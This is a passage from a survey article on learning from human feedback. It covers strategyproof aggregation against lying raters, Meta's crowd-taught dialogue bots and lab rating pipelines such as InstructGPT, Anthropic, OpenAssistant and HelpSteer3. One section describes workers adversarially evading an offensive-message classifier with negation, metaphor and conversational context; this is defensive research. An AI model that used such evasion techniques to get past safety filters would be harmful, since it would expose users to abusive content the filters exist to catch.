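Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a single strategic rater can reduce the average reward under one existing method almost to zero, even though a very good agent is available. The rater claims a strong preference about a feature that matters to nobody, herself included, and no honest rater's labels outweigh hers on that feature.

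Strategyproof methods exist, but Kleine Buening and colleagues show that without further assumptions, any such method can, in the worst case, achieve no more than 1/*k* of the best achievable average reward, where *k* is the number of raters. For 40 raters, that is 2.5%. Their proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. As they describe it, a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Following one rater works badly if all the others disagree with her, and both fixed options may be poor. Because this is a worst-case bound, a strategyproof method may do better with a typical crowd.

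They get around the theorem by using medians. The developer fits a separate set of feature weights to each rater's labels and takes the median across raters for each feature. Suppose five raters' true weights on warmth are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the last rater exaggerates hers to 10, the mean jumps from 0.54 to 2.36, but the median stays at 0.5. She can move the median only by reporting a weight below 0.5, which moves it further from her true weight.

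Because labels reveal each rater's weights only roughly, the method works with a range of plausible weights for each rater and picks the agent that does best under the least favourable median in that range. Two guarantees follow, up to constants and logarithms, for *d* features and *n* labels from each of *k* raters:

$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{loss of average reward} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^{*} k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

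The two κ terms grow when a rater's comparisons leave out relevant kinds of behaviour. To limit the loss, the comparisons only need to cover the best agent's behaviour, but limiting what a rater can gain by lying requires them to cover every behaviour the agent could adopt, because a lying rater might steer the agent towards any of them.

Under this formula, keeping the loss small takes a lot of data. More raters shrink the first term, because the median of a large group tends to lie closer to the mean, but the second term grows with *k*. To double the number of raters without increasing that term, the developer needs four times as many labels from each, or eight times as many in total. Crowdsourcing projects, however, tend to have many people who each label a little.

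The assumptions are also restrictive. The agent must be able to adjust the average level of each feature separately. It couldn't in the example with two styles, where it could become more direct only by giving up warmth, and a real agent faces many such trade-offs, for instance between brevity and completeness. Rewards must be linear in features that the developer already knows, and any raters who lie must do so consistently, by following the Bradley–Terry formula with a false set of weights. The data must also identify each rater, because the method fits each person separately.

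Other researchers have proposed payment rules that make honest labels profitable, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think these rules are often impractical. Hao and Duan propose a scheme that collects feedback in sequence and gradually gives more weight to accurate raters. They assume that raters try to influence the estimated reward, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters care about the agent's final behaviour.

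The guarantee against lying covers a rater who acts alone, but not several raters who coordinate or one person with several accounts. Even then, the median for each feature stays within the honest raters' range as long as honest raters are the majority. Strategyproofness also doesn't help against someone who sincerely wants a harmful agent. The method counts that person's truthful labels as one more preference to satisfy, so a developer who wants to exclude them needs a different kind of filter.

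## Experiments in which paid workers taught a dialogue system

The models in the previous section treat a rater as a set of probabilities, but the experiments in this section used real crowd workers. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers at Facebook (later Meta) paid workers to talk to a program and judge or correct its replies, then used the results as its next batch of training data. The programs were far weaker than today's assistants, so the comparisons between teaching methods matter more than the scores. The five main studies share an author, Jason Weston, and reuse one another's methods, so their results are not fully independent.

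### Learning from a teacher's comments

Li, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop*, built a bot that answered questions about films. A teacher asked a question, the bot picked an answer from a list of candidates, and the teacher wrote a comment, for example that the bot had named a genre when the question asked for a writer. Some correct answers also earned a numerical reward. Rewards are easy to learn from because the researchers can train the bot to repeat the rewarded answers, whereas a comment is a sentence with no score.

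The solution, which Weston had proposed earlier, was to train the bot to predict the comment. In one scripted exchange, the teacher asked who acted in *Licence to Kill*, the bot answered "Billy Madison", and the teacher replied that the answer was Timothy Dalton. The bot's network gives each candidate answer *c* a probability $p_c$ and represents it by a list of numbers $y_c$. To predict the comment, the network combines the question with the sum

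$$o = \sum_c p_c\,y_c + p_a\,\beta$$

where *a* is the answer the bot gave and β is a learned marker for that answer. The network can predict a comment about Timothy Dalton more easily if the sum contains more of Timothy Dalton's numbers. It can predict a "no" more easily if the marker is weak, once it has learned that a strong marker goes with praise. Training on the comment therefore raises the probability of Timothy Dalton and lowers that of Billy Madison, and the bot uses the same probabilities to choose its next answers.

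Li and colleagues kept the bot fixed while it answered a large batch of questions, then retrained it on all the feedback. Retraining after every comment would have been impractical with real people, because many workers talk to copies of the bot at once and the copies would have to be kept synchronized. In simulations with scripted teachers, the size of the batch made little difference. Bai and colleagues later used the same approach at Anthropic, retraining weekly.

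The bot also had to try answers other than the one it rated highest. When Li and colleagues updated it in small steps from rewards alone, it could get stuck on a few answers and never discover better ones. Training the bot to predict comments on its answers, with one large batch per round, made accuracy unstable. In a test on short stories about people moving between rooms, accuracy over six rounds was 99%, 96%, 100%, 30%, 100% and 29%. Once the bot was nearly always right, almost every comment in the next batch was praise, and the network learned to predict the same comment regardless of the answer. The bot then did badly for a round and received many critical comments, which helped it recover.

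Giving equal weight to different kinds of comment kept accuracy at 97% or above. Having the bot answer at random half the time also worked, but a quarter of the time was not enough. Paid teachers will tolerate that many random answers, but ordinary users presumably won't, so rebalancing the comments looks more practical outside a laboratory.

Li and colleagues collected only one batch of feedback from real workers. They trained the bot on 1,000 worker-written questions with correct answers, gathered workers' comments on its answers to another 10,000, and tested it on about 8,000 more. For comparison, they also trained it on scripted comments and on correct answers alone.

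| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,000 correct answers | 33.3% |
| 1,000 correct answers and 10,000 scripted comments saying only right or wrong | 38.2% |
| 1,000 correct answers and 10,000 comments by workers | 43.1% |
| 1,000 correct answers and 10,000 scripted comments that gave the answer when the bot was wrong | 47.3% |
| 5,000 correct answers | 42.9% |
| 10,000 correct answers | 47.6% |

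The workers' comments helped about as much as 4,000 additional correct answers. The scripted comments suggest that the benefit came mainly from supplying the answer, since comments that did so added 14 points and those that only said whether an answer was right added about 5. Also rewarding every correct answer raised the result with workers' comments only to 44.1%, and those rewards came from the film database, not the workers.

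The comments in this experiment saved no labelling effort, because the workers saw the correct answer before they commented. The researchers therefore already had 10,000 correct answers, which would have taught the bot more if used directly. The result still shows that a network can learn from freely worded comments, which could be useful where knowledgeable people comment anyway.

### Knowing when to ask for a correction

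Li and colleagues' bot received a comment on every answer, but in ordinary conversation most messages do not comment on the previous one. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019), by Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, described a "self-feeding chatbot" that had to detect when a correction was needed. After each message from its human partner, a classifier trained on 1,000 exchanges rated by workers estimated the partner's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1.

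If the estimate was above 0.5, the conversation went on and the partner's message became an example for the bot to imitate. If it was below 0.5, the bot apologised and asked what it could have said instead.

One recorded conversation shows both cases. A worker asked whether the bot would rather picnic at the beach or in the woods, and the bot replied that it was seeing a doctor about its knees. The worker said this made no sense. The low estimate triggered an apology and a request for a correction, and the worker answered that the bot could have chosen the beach or the woods. The picnic question and this correction, exactly as typed, became a pair in the training data. The bot then asked for a new topic, and the worker asked whether it travelled. It replied that it wanted to go to Paris and make clothes. The worker said that was interesting and that they had never been to Paris. Because the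 worker showed no sign of annoyance, this reply became a line for the bot to imitate in a similar conversation.

In a sample of 200 corrections, 53% were lines that the bot could have used word for word. The rest were suggestions, instructions or lists of options, such as "you could have chosen the beach or the woods", which would be odd for the bot to say. Hancock and colleagues used the corrections as they were and trained the bot to predict them as a separate task, as Li and colleagues had done with comments. The two tasks shared one network.

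The test was to pick the real human reply to a message from 20 candidates. Trained on 20,000 lines of conversation between people, the bot chose correctly 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 imitated messages raised this to 35.4%, adding 60,000 corrections raised it to 37.8%, and adding both raised it to 39.7%. Adding 20,000 corrections did about as well as adding 60,000 imitated messages, probably because each correction addressed a mistake the bot had actually made. When the bot started with 131,000 lines of human conversation, the gain from adding both shrank to 1.6 points, from 44.7% to 46.3%.

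These gains depended on recognising when users were dissatisfied. The classifier detected 84% of the bot's mistakes (recall), and 84% of the replies it flagged were mistakes (precision). Hancock and colleagues also tried having the bot ask for help whenever it was unsure what to say. At the best setting, this method detected nearly every mistake, but only 39% of the replies it flagged were mistakes. A bot may be unsure because several different replies would be acceptable. For example, a question about seafood can get an enthusiastic answer or a disgusted one.

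Estimated satisfaction was much less useful for identifying good replies. When Hancock and colleagues trained the bot on its own replies with estimated satisfaction above 0.5, accuracy fell from 30.3% to 22.7%. People complain about a bad reply in a few recognisable ways, but after a good one they mostly carry on talking. Developers who use implicit feedback from today's chat logs may face the same imbalance.

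Nobody in this experiment judged whether the retrained bot was better to talk to. Picking a human line from 20 candidates is a convenient test, but it counts a sensible reply as an error if the person wrote a different one.

### Ratings, comments and corrections compared

In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) had people judge the retrained bots and collected several kinds of feedback on the same replies. They first asked 152 workers what they would want from a chatbot with internet access and got 1,108 tasks, such as choosing gravel for a driveway. Other workers then tried to complete these tasks with one of several bots.

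After each reply, the worker marked it as good or bad. If it was bad, the worker wrote what was wrong and chose whether the fault lay in the search query, the use of the search results, or somewhere else. The worker then supplied a better query, picked out the relevant passage from the results, or wrote a better reply. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a user asks what is happening in F1, the bot searches for a statistical measure of that name, and the worker replaces the query with "Formula 1 news". After a correction, the conversation continued with the correction in place, so that an early mistake didn't spoil the rest.

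The researchers retrained two bots of about 3 billion parameters each, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR. Both searched the internet, but BlenderBot 2 wrote its reply directly from the results, while SeeKeR first extracted the relevant knowledge from them. The table gives the share of replies that workers judged good after retraining.

| Feedback used | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
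| Written comments on what was wrong | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Good/bad ratings, used to choose among draft replies | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Good/bad ratings, used to guide each word | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Corrected replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to the part at fault | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Corrections to the part at fault and good/bad ratings | 47.0% | 59.1% |

The fourth row refers to Director, a method in which a second output of the network scores every possible next word by how well it suits a reply that workers would call good. The bot combines this score with the word's usual probability.

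Corrected replies worked better than ratings for BlenderBot 2, but ratings worked better for SeeKeR. This is probably because ratings help a bot choose among replies it can already produce, as Xu and colleagues point out for the method that chooses among drafts. About half of SeeKeR's replies were good before any feedback, so it had more good replies to choose from. A weaker bot needs examples of good replies, which corrections provide.

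Correcting the part of the system at fault worked better than correcting the final reply on both bots. On BlenderBot 2, it cut the share of replies with a bad search query from 12.1% to 8.4%. Correcting the final reply doesn't teach the bot what to search for, and it left the share almost unchanged at 11.6%.

The comparison uses the same conversations throughout, but the number of labels and the effort behind them differ. In the first round's training data, workers rated all 38,523 replies and rewrote only 6,601. For BlenderBot 2, the much smaller set of rewritten replies produced the larger gain, although the researchers could also train on replies that workers had marked as good. Because rewriting takes longer, a developer would want to know the gain per dollar, which these figures don't include.

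The ranking also depends on how well each training method uses its feedback. Xu and colleagues trained the bots to predict written comments, following Li and Hancock, and acknowledge that a better method might make more use of the comments. On BlenderBot 2, all three methods that used only ratings raised the share of good replies, but workers' average score for the whole conversation fell from 3.09 out of 5 to between 2.83 and 3.07. Training with corrected replies raised it to 3.37.

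Later work continued to use both ratings and corrections, but in different forms. For example, InstructGPT was trained on rankings and demonstrations, and *HelpSteer3* includes written criticism and edits.

### Letting workers choose the lesson

In all these experiments, workers responded to whatever the bot said. Workers can also look for what the bot most needs to learn, if they have an incentive. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Dungeon*, turned this search into a contest called Mechanical Turker Descent. The agent, a dragon in a text adventure game, had to turn an English command into a sequence of moves, such as going to the tower and putting an axe in a chest. It did not converse.

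Thirty workers competed in each of five rounds. Each wrote at least ten commands with the correct moves, and the researchers trained a separate dragon on each worker's examples together with the data from earlier rounds. A worker's score was her dragon's accuracy on the other workers' examples and on a shared test set. The top scorer received $13, and workers down to nineteenth place received smaller prizes, for a total of $60 per round. The researchers then added all the examples to the shared training data for the next round.

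The scoring discourages most ways of doing the job badly. An easy example teaches the worker's own dragon nothing new and gives rivals easy points. An impossibly hard one may lower rivals' scores, but it also goes into her own dragon's training data, where it doesn't help. When 30 people take part, two friends who coordinate can affect only a small part of each other's scores. But like other checks based on agreement, the contest would not expose a mistake that most workers share.

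For the same total pay, dragons trained on contest data carried out 41.8% of test commands correctly, compared with 33.4% for dragons trained on examples that workers wrote for a fixed fee. Yang and colleagues also ran reduced versions of the contest. When each worker wrote exactly ten examples and wasn't told what the dragon could already do, accuracy was 38.6%. Telling workers whether the current dragon already got each example right raised it to 40.2%, and also letting them write more than ten raised it to the full contest's 41.8%. The prizes and the leaderboard therefore seem to have mattered more than the information about the dragon.

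Part of the gain arose because workers on a fixed fee made little effort. In an early run, a worker who had done both versions wrote on a forum that there was no reason to try hard without a bonus. The researchers then barred people from doing both and repeated the experiments. The test set also favoured the contest, because much of it came from contest examples. On the fixed-fee workers' own test examples, the version of the contest with ten examples per worker led by only 47.8% to 46.1%. The contest helped most with long commands. Dragons trained in the full contest carried out 22.6% of four-move commands correctly, against 9.4% for the others, but did slightly worse on single moves.

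In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) used a similar idea to improve a classifier that detects offensive messages. They trained a first version on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and asked workers to write messages that it would label safe but that nobody should send to someone they had just met online. The researchers collected 1,000 successful messages, retrained the classifier on them, and repeated the process twice. They separately collected 3,000 messages from workers who were simply asked to write something offensive.

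Workers told to beat the classifier used less profanity in their offensive messages. It appeared in 1% to 3% of these messages, compared with about 18% of the ordinary offensive ones. The adversarial messages relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world. Beating the classifier also became harder. Workers beat the first version an average of 4.56 times out of a possible 5, but only 1.6 times by the third round.

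Dinan and colleagues evaluated the classifiers by F1 score, which combines the share of offensive messages caught with the share of flagged messages that are offensive.

| Training data added to the Wikipedia comments | Adversarial messages | Ordinary offensive messages | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 68.1 | 83.3 |
| 3,000 ordinary offensive messages | 41.8 | 88.0 | 82.1 |
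| 3,000 adversarial messages | 67.6 | 83.7 | 78.0 |

The original classifier scored zero on the adversarial set because a message entered that set only if the classifier had missed it. The second and third rows are a fairer comparison because both use the same number of new messages. Adversarial messages helped much more against adversarial attacks, but lowered the score on the original Wikipedia comments by about 5 points. The retrained classifier caught more of the offensive Wikipedia comments, but only 71% of the comments it flagged were offensive, down from 85%.

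The workers still had new ideas after three rounds. When Dinan and colleagues let them add a message to an existing conversation, their average score against the improved classifier went back up to 2.89. One worker replied to someone who had mentioned working at a gas station by talking about a dream of not working in one. No word in the message is offensive, so a classifier that reads only that message has little evidence to judge it by. Another classifier, trained on such messages, scored 66.4 when it could read the preceding conversation and 59.0 when it couldn't.

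The scoring has a loophole, since a worker could also earn a point by submitting a harmless sentence and claiming that it was offensive. Dinan and colleagues found the collected messages clearly offensive, and the points carried no money. With cash prizes for beating the classifier, a developer would want other people to confirm each label. (Researchers later reused this dataset to simulate trolls.)

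### Paid teachers and ordinary users

In all five studies, the researchers decided what feedback people gave and what the system learned from it, which allowed comparisons that records of real use rarely offer. The teachers were also unusually cooperative. Li and colleagues told workers that they would reject work with copied or overused comments, and Yang and colleagues withheld payment if any of a worker's examples was invalid. Even Dinan's attackers attacked on request and labelled their attacks honestly.

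Hancock and colleagues came closest to ordinary conditions. They filtered nothing, and later found typing mistakes, poor replies, and workers who had misunderstood the instructions or treated the chatbot as a search engine. The chatbot still improved, so the method can tolerate some carelessness, though they didn't measure how much of it the conversations contained.

Other researchers have preferred to remove such data. In *Estimating Subjective Crowd-Evaluations as an Additional Objective to Improve Natural Language Generation*, Nyberg, Manuvinakurike and Paetzel-Prüsmann (2021) trained a game-playing agent's language model to predict how excited or frustrated workers had found each line. They manually flagged workers who answered at random and replaced their ratings, which is feasible for a dataset of 1,512 lines but not for millions of users.

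The systems' small size also limits the conclusions. Hancock's bot chose each reply from 127,712 stored lines, using a network of one or two layers. In Xu's experiment, the ranking of feedback types differed between two bots of equal size, so there is little reason to expect either ranking to hold for a modern assistant. The data may remain useful longer than the rankings, since feedback on the 3-billion-parameter bots also helped train the 175-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3.

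Xu and colleagues doubted that their ranking would hold for the public. Unpaid users may give up on a chatbot that keeps presenting them with forms, so a less informative signal could teach the bot more if many more people supply it. Xu and colleagues also warned that users could teach a bot misinformation or abuse, a risk they could not measure with paid workers.

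## How laboratories collect and check ratings at scale

To train an assistant, a company needs tens of thousands of judgements. It buys most of them from strangers and has to decide how much checking to pay for. Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of how they collected and checked these judgements. According to an analysis cited in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), developers of major models have since almost stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds and training. Much of the public information about current practice comes from open datasets and journalists.

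### One pipeline, from recruitment to dismissal

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account, though it covers summaries rather than chat replies. The researchers trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. In an earlier OpenAI project, raters had liked summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor, so the new project aimed to get raters to judge as the researchers did.

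The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few early raters, and then wrote instructions. They recruited a larger group of raters through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, and paid them by the hour.

New raters went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. After some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers' choices often enough.

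Before reading a post, raters wrote down what each of two summaries of it seemed to mean. In one post, for example, a dog owner had found only one flea treatment that worked, Comfortis, and worried about its side effects. A summary listed Comfortis among the products that fleas were becoming resistant to. A rater who has already written "Comfortis no longer works" is more likely to notice the mistake when reading the post. Raters then compared the summaries and recorded their choice and their confidence on a nine-point scale.

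Laboratories have made gold questions in at least two ways. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an OpenAI project, Scale had several trusted raters label the same items and used the ones they agreed on as gold questions. This method is cheap, but it selects easy items, so it catches careless raters better than it tests judgement on close calls. For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, the researchers labelled about 100 comparisons themselves and gave them to every rater.

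Stiennon's team relied more on overlapping labels. Most comparisons went to only one rater, but 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool. The researchers also labelled some comparisons themselves as a spot check. In most batches they included comparisons between summaries by an early model and summaries by the Reddit users, to see whether the raters' standards were drifting. The raters' rate of preference between the two stayed roughly constant.

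At OpenAI, Stiennon and colleagues gave raters regular feedback, including examples where they had disagreed with others, and took questions in a chat room, office hours and video calls. They kept good raters for the whole project and dismissed the lowest-performing ones. In another OpenAI project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second rater often wrote detailed comments on the first one's work, and the first could reply.

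Raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on the comparisons that the researchers had labelled most, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. If every pair had a correct answer and the researchers' errors were independent, even a perfect rater would match a researcher on only about 84% of pairs. Agreement was much higher, at about 95%, among researchers who had discussed the comparisons with each other.

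### A rare test of whether checking helps

Stiennon and colleagues also found that removing doubtful labels generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels improved the model less than high-confidence ones but were still worth including. Leaving out the raters with the poorest agreement didn't help either.

One would expect this if most of the doubtful labels were still right. Taking the majority vote of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually preferred to spend the money on labelling three different pairs.

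The test shows little about what would have happened without any screening, because the worst raters had already failed the training or lost their jobs. And if accuracy means predicting the choices of raters from the same workforce, the test could not reveal a bias they all shared.

### Five projects compared

Later projects differed in whom they hired and what they checked. The agreement figures in the table can't be used to rank these projects, because the tasks were different and the last figure is on another scale.

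| Project | Raters | Material | Main check | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Contractors from a freelancing site and two labelling companies | 64,832 comparisons | Ongoing comparison with researchers' choices | About 73% with researchers, 72% with one another |
| Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 contractors | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | Screening test | 72.6% with one another |
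| Bai and colleagues | About 30 regular workers and a larger, changing group | About 162,000 comparisons | Spot checks of workers' writing | About 63% with researchers |
| Kilcher and colleagues | Over 13,500 volunteers | 161,443 messages and 461,292 ratings | Review by other volunteers and moderators | – |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Over 6,400 contractors | 40,476 comparisons | Three to five labels per pair, then removal of outliers | Weighted kappa of 0.89 after removal |

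#### Screening for agreement: InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues chose their contractors with a four-part test. Candidates flagged sensitive content, ranked answers, wrote replies to sensitive prompts, and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and scored the written replies from 1 to 7. They aimed for at least 75% agreement and a writing score of 6, but treated both as soft limits.

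Soft limits make sense for a short test. On 50 pairs, a candidate who would agree with the researchers 80% of the time in the long run has about a 19% chance of scoring below 75%.

This kind of screening also affects whose preferences the model learns. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) classes InstructGPT's raters as an extension of its designers, because the designers selected people who already agreed with them. The designers also changed their priorities during the project, telling contractors to put helpfulness first when labeling training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A helpful but slightly inaccurate answer could therefore win a comparison in training that it would lose in the final evaluation.

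Two results suggest that InstructGPT learned more than the quirks of a few contractors. Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of raters in the held-out group 69.6% of the time. A separate set of unscreened raters also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. But the researchers did not train a model on unscreened raters' labels for comparison, so the results don't show what the screening test added.

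#### Spot checks of writing: Anthropic

Bai and colleagues chose workers for their writing rather than for the quality of their labels. They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its replies well, and that writing would be easier to check than labels. They began with American workers on Mechanical Turk who held the platform's "Master" qualification. About 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the data, so the researchers mainly read those workers' conversations, looking for sophistication and variety. They invited the best workers to continue and banned a few who did very poor work.

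The researchers vetted a second group of workers on Upwork in a similar way. Upwork made it easy to pay by the hour, which they found encouraged very high-quality conversations. Workers on Mechanical Turk were paid by the task and produced data much faster. The two groups had about the same number of regular workers, but the Mechanical Turk group supplied 80–85% of the comparisons in a typical week.

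Bai and colleagues had tried more conventional checks. Gold questions were hard to use because each worker held a different conversation and the models kept changing. When workers reviewed one another's conversations, those who chose difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores, because it was harder to choose between the two replies. Dismissing workers for low agreement would have removed some whose conversations were most useful.

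The light checking let some errors through. Workers often preferred replies with broken links, though clicking the links would have revealed the problem. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, the researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, though they suspected the sample was unrepresentative. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. This can happen if the workers' errors are partly random, because training a model on many workers' judgments averages those errors out.

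Bai and colleagues point out that they trained a useful assistant without sophisticated quality controls, but *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a paper from Nvidia, classes their dataset as poor in quality, partly because the controls were limited. Both could be right, since cleaner labels might have made the assistant better still. A fair test would label the same conversations once with limited controls and once with sophisticated ones, then compare models trained on each set.

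#### Volunteers who review one another: OpenAssistant

Kilcher and colleagues had their 13,500 volunteers check one another because they could not interview them all. Each contribution was a small task, such as writing a prompt, replying as the assistant, or ranking other people's replies. Several volunteers reviewed each opening prompt before a conversation could continue from it. When several users marked a message as spam, the website removed it automatically. Messages marked as hateful, sexual or containing personal information went to human moderators.

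Volunteers earned points and places on leaderboards. They received many of the points for a reply later, if other volunteers ranked it highly, and they could lose points when others marked a message as spam. A "Trollboard" ranked users by the reports, negative labels and down-votes on their contributions, which helped a small group of moderators decide whose work to read first. However, someone who wrote nothing and ranked other people's replies dishonestly might not have appeared on it.

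To evaluate the moderation, Kilcher and colleagues ran an automatic toxicity detector on 74,781 messages, of which 3,422 had been deleted. Deleted messages had higher average scores in all six categories. For attacks on someone's identity, the average was 0.65% for deleted messages and 0.12% for the rest. It is unsurprising that even deleted messages scored low, since moderators could also delete a message for a factual error, and deleting a message removed every reply to it.

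The volunteers were unrepresentative of the public. In a survey with 270 responses, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. A few very active users contributed a large share of the data. This was also true of paid projects. For example, five contractors supplied about half the data for *WebGPT*.

On some benchmarks but not others, models trained on the rankings with RLHF beat models trained only on demonstrations. Kilcher and colleagues suspect this was partly because volunteers had ranked replies written by people, while the reward model had to score replies written by a language model. If so, better-behaved volunteers would not have solved the problem.

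#### Several labels per pair: HelpSteer3-Preference

Nvidia took the opposite approach to Stiennon's and bought three to five labels for every pair in its dataset. Scale AI supplied the raters for general, scientific and coding tasks, and Translated, a language company, supplied those for other languages. Raters chose from six levels, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Nvidia kept the three labels closest to each other for each pair and discarded the pair if those labels differed by more than 2.

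The paper describes the resulting weighted kappa of 0.89 as strong reliability and credits recruitment, quality control and the removal of outliers. Removing outliers could produce a figure this high on its own. Any five raters will include at least three who agree on which answer is better, and labels on the same side of the scale never differ by more than 2, so the pair of answers will never fail the test for large disagreements.

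If five people all clicked at random, keeping the closest three labels would give a weighted kappa of about 0.89. With only three random clickers per pair, discarding the pairs that failed the test would still give about 0.83. Nvidia's previous dataset shows how large the effect may be. Zhang and colleagues calculated a weighted kappa of 0.389 from individual judgements in HelpSteer2, while Nvidia reports 0.878 for the filtered preference labels. (The two figures may not cover exactly the same pairs.)

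On RM-Bench, a test of picking the better answer, a reward model trained on labels from Nvidia's raters scored 82.4%, about 10 points above the previous best. This shows that the raters weren't clicking at random. But the improvement can't be credited to the quality checks, because the new dataset was also larger and more varied than its predecessor.

The supplier may have affected the labels as well. Scale's raters mostly called one answer "better", while Translated's more often said "slightly better". The researchers suggest that Scale may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements, though Translated's prompts may also have been easier.

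Some recent projects do not try to make raters agree. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India labelled replies by their own opinions. At least ten people judged each of about 2,600 prompts. A labelling company set the raters' pay at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Gold questions cannot test opinions, so developers of such projects have to control quality mainly through recruitment and training.

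### From general crowds to specialists and AI raters

Crowdsourcing has become less common in research on language processing. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how papers report their labelling, found that its share fell from 46.7% in 2018–2021 to 25.0% in 2022–2025. Over the same period, the share that mentioned training the raters rose from 12.9% to 21.0%. These figures are only an indirect guide to what AI companies do.

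AI models now do some of the rating. Two well-known preference datasets from 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar, used GPT-4 as the rater. For *TaP* (2025), which also used AI raters, researchers checked a sample of 300 prompts. People agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time, people and models agreed about 80–90% of the time, and different models agreed more than 90% of the time. Agreement between models is weak evidence of quality, because models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

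*HelpSteer3-Preference* gives two reasons for keeping people. A reward model can inherit the errors of its AI rater, and GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. The Nvidia researchers also note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025 despite having the strongest models. Nvidia barred its own raters from using language models. (Raters elsewhere have lost contracts for using them.)

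As assistants improved, the companies needed raters who could follow more difficult answers. Scale began with large numbers of contractors doing simple labelling and gradually hired people with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees. Metz (2025) reports in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* that OpenAI said it had been winding down its work with Scale because it needed more specialised data. OpenAI turned increasingly to suppliers such as Mercor, which finds experts for AI companies. The announcement came days after Meta, a competitor, took a 49% stake in Scale, but OpenAI said it had made the decision before the deal.

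Some specialists now write tasks as well as judge answers. Digital Today, citing a Business Insider report from April 2026, describes an OpenAI project called Stagecraft, run through the labelling company Handshake AI. Its 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers came from occupations including farming, composing and flying aircraft. Each based a character on their work experience and wrote a request as if to a colleague, with the context, reference material and expected result.

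Specialists often score answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. In its coding guidelines, for example, Nvidia told raters to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style. Rubrics can make specialists' judgements more consistent, but they also give whoever writes them more control over what counts as a good answer.

Screening has become partly automatic. The Turkish news site bianet reported in 2026 that applicants to several suppliers were interviewed on video by an AI avatar, which assessed their speech as well as their answers. Mercor claims to accept only 1–2% of applicants. That rate depends on how many people apply, so it doesn't show that the interview picks good raters. Some applicants with doctorates said they could see no pattern in who got work.

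Qualified raters may also lack the time to use their knowledge. One contractor told bianet that the client had sharply cut the time allowed for each task and that she wasn't paid for work beyond the limit. In *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, Casilli quotes a newspaper interview with a rater of Google's AI products who had ten minutes for each task. In that time, a chemist may be able to spot an implausible claim but not to check the sources for a long answer.

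Specialists do not always agree with each other either. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines the MultiPref dataset, in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. About half the dataset therefore has no expert majority, and a developer who wants one must break the tie by some rule or pay for a third opinion.

### Project Lily

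*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media based on leaked documents, is the most detailed recent account of rating at OpenAI. It reports that the company hires hundreds of contractors to rate replies to real ChatGPT prompts. Contractors pick a task from a dashboard and read the prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation. They then summarise what they think the user wants, and rate and criticise a set of replies.

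According to one guide, replies should show an understanding of the user's intent, help accurately, and sound clear, natural and suitably warm. Other documents show contractors teaching ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as human. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

The summary resembles the notes that Stiennon's raters wrote before comparing, but it addresses a different problem. Lily's contractors, like InstructGPT's, have to guess what the user wanted, and the summary records that guess for a reviewer to check. If two contractors rate a reply differently, their summaries may show that they understood the request differently, though not which of them understood it correctly.

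Extra context about the user makes guessing easier but reduces privacy. Contractors don't see usernames, but some tasks include a summary of ChatGPT's memories of the user, which can mention where the person lives and what they have used the chatbot for. OpenAI runs conversations through a model that removes personal information, but acknowledges that the model can miss details and delete others unnecessarily. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote. Meta faces the same trade-off, and told Fortune (2025) that it limits what contractors see but lets them use certain personal information in projects on personalisation.

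## Tests of whether ratings measure answer quality

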